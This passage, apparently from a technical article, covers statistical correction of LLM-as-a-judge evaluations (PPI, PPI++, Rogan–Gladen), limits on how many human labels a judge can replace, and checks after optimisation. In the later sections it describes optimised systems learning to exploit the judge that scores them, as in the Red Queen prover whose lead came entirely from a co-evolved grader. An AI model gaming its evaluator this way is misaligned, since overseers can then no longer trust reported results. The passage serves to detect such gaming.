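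The baseline may also have been unusually weak. Its fixed judge was the AI Scientist's reviewer prompt, which accepted only 1% of the finished writer's papers. A search can't identify better writers with a judge that rejects almost everything, so part of the gap may come from the choice of judge rather than from keeping it fixed. In a separate experiment with a different model, a fixed judge had the opposite problem. By the end, it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so the search had nothing left to improve.

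### Correcting the average with a small human sample

People could have graded a sample of those papers. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines such a sample with a judge's verdicts on a much larger set to estimate the average verdict people would give.

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 outputs. People grade a random 200 of them and pass 61%, while the judge passes 72% of the same 200. The judge is therefore about 11 points too lenient, and the corrected estimate for the full set is $70 - 11 = 59\%$. This is two points below the people's 61% because the sample seems slightly easier than the full set, with the judge passing 72% of the sample and 70% overall.

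Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the uncertainty of this estimate. If the judge passes a share $p$ of $n$ outputs, and on $m$ labelled outputs it disagrees with people at a rate $d$ and is too lenient by $b$ on average, the standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{d - b^2}{m}}.$$

If the judge and the people disagree on 21% of the sample, the standard error of the corrected estimate is $\sqrt{0.21/10{,}000 + (0.21 - 0.11^2)/200} = 0.032$, or 3.2 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 3.4 points, so adding 10,000 judge verdicts hardly improves the precision. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labels used to measure the judge's leniency. If the judge and the people disagreed on 25% or more of the sample, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the human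 labels alone.

A tuned version, called PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge less weight when it is less informative. In the example, it moves the people's 61% down by 1.2 points instead of two. An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing. It calculates how often the judge recognises good and bad outputs, then works back from the judge's overall pass rate. The table applies each method to the example:

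| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70% | 0.5 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 61% | 3.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 57% | 5.3 points |
| PPI | 59% | 3.2 points |
| PPI++ | 60% | 2.9 points |

The judge alone gives the smallest standard error but the worst estimate, because a standard error doesn't include bias. Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples PPI is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and that PPI++ makes the best possible use of pass-or-fail verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluations still treat the judge's verdicts as correct or rely on informal fixes, such as combining several prompts.

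These calculations require a random sample. If the developer asks people to grade only the outputs that look doubtful, the correction will probably be wrong, because the judge probably makes more mistakes on those outputs than on the rest. Newer methods can use earlier results to choose what to label next, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains, but they have to account for that choice in the calculation.

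PPI corrects the average of the judge's verdicts but doesn't change individual verdicts, so a search that rewards each output separately will still reward the ones the judge overrates. The method is also too imprecise to compare every candidate in a search. With 200 labels for each of two systems, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points. PPI is more useful for measuring the few systems that a developer might deploy.

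### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any correction of this kind can help. They measure the benefit as the factor by which the judge increases the effective number of human labels. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, then even with unlimited judge verdicts

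$$\text{factor} \le \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

They then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, and the factor therefore at most 2, if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than people pass the system's outputs. For example, if people would pass 90% of a system's outputs and the judge agrees with them on 50% to 90% of outputs, the judge can replace at most half of the human labels.

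This condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because a judge that passed everything would agree with people on 90% of those outputs. The same limit applies, with "pass" and "fail" swapped, to a system whose outputs people usually reject.

In the earlier example, the judge disagrees with people on 21% of the outputs and people fail 39%, so the limit of 2 doesn't apply. Dorner and colleagues give a looser limit for such cases. If the judge makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the system it evaluates, the factor is at most $2/\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is about 0.54, which gives a limit of about 3.7. The judge's actual correlation with human verdicts allows a factor of only about 1.4, so the 200 labels are worth at most about 290. The limits describe the best case, and a real judge may fall well short of them.

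Dorner and colleagues found the same in their experiments. When they used leading models of the time to judge others on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the factor was often well below 2. It exceeded 2 only for Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model than its judges. With GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, the factor came close to 2 for some chatbots but never reached it. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict raised the factor somewhat, but not above 2 when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

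The proof assumes random sampling and covers only corrections that are right on average and treat the judge as a black box. Its result matters most where judging a task is about as hard as doing it. If checking a mathematical proof is much easier than finding one, a grader can be right far more often than the prover and save more labels. Developers may also have enough labels to train a specialised judge. Dividing the outputs into groups and sampling from each rarely raised the saving above a factor of two for the strongest models.

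Developers cannot safely measure a judge's leniency once and reuse the correction for every later version of a system, as Dorner and colleagues show. With 85% agreement, a judge's average can be up to 15 points too high for one system and 15 points too low for another. The judge could then rank the worse one first even if the two systems' true pass rates differed by almost 30 points.

They also describe a case in which a judge ranks systems in exactly the wrong order. This happens when the judge's own answers to a set of yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and every system tested is right wherever the judge is right. The systems then differ only on questions the judge got wrong, where correct answers are marked as errors, so better systems score lower. A search that started with outputs worse than its judge could produce and ended with better ones might run into the same problem.

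### Checks after optimisation

Developers can check an optimised system in several ways, and each check detects a different problem:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New human labels on the system's own outputs | Over-optimisation against the judge | Faults that the graders also overlook |
| A different judge for reporting | Tricks that work only on the judge used in the search | Biases that both judges share |
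| Published validation details | Selection bias and changing criteria | Anything that the developer did not measure |

New human labels are the most direct evidence of whether a judge still matches human verdicts. A developer can mix random outputs from before and after optimisation and have people grade them without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge was two points too lenient before optimisation and 11 points too lenient after it, the system has probably learned to exploit the judge. With 200 labels at each stage and 21% disagreement, this nine-point change would be about two standard errors, just enough to detect.

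The labels must come from people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) studies a self-improving system with 54 reference labels for code quality. Human experts supplied only 15 of them, and a model calibrated to those experts supplied the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model.

Checking results with a different AI judge costs less than checking them with people. The survey of self-improving agents by Ren and colleagues recommends using one judge to drive the search and another, with a stronger model or a different rubric, to report the results. Results from the Red Queen system show why this is useful. Three AI graders gave its best prover an average of 4.33 points out of 7 on 20 olympiad problems, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed prover. One of these graders had evolved alongside the Red Queen prover. When Iacob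 and colleagues excluded its scores, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.03 and the hand-designed one 4.08, so the lead had come entirely from that grader.

Ren and colleagues also want developers to calibrate the reporting judge with targeted human review, and to publish its model version, prompt, rubric and budget. The budget matters because a judge that can take more steps or use more tools may give different scores. If the developer doesn't report it, readers can't tell whether the system improved or the judging changed.

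*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) turns such advice into a form with 45 questions on five cards. The cards cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final judge and its evaluation. Developers state which models and prompts they tried, how each performed, why they stopped, and whether they changed the criteria along the way.

Readers can tell from these details how much selection bias to expect in an accuracy figure and whether some human labels may follow an older standard.

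Chehbouni and colleagues recommend building one set of examples both to tune the judge and to check its validity, so developers who use the cards should add a separate test set and report how many times they have used that set. The recommended set also combines random examples with deliberately hard ones. The hard ones help find weaknesses, but only the random ones can be used in a calculation like PPI. Chehbouni and colleagues based the cards on existing research and did not test whether they lead to better judges.

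The questions include how often developers will re-evaluate a judge that stays in use. Companies update or withdraw commercial models, sometimes without notice, so the same prompt may later run on a different model. Developers are therefore asked to record the model's version and the date of access on the cards. If either has changed, the developer should have the judge regrade some of the original human-labelled items before relying on the old agreement figures.
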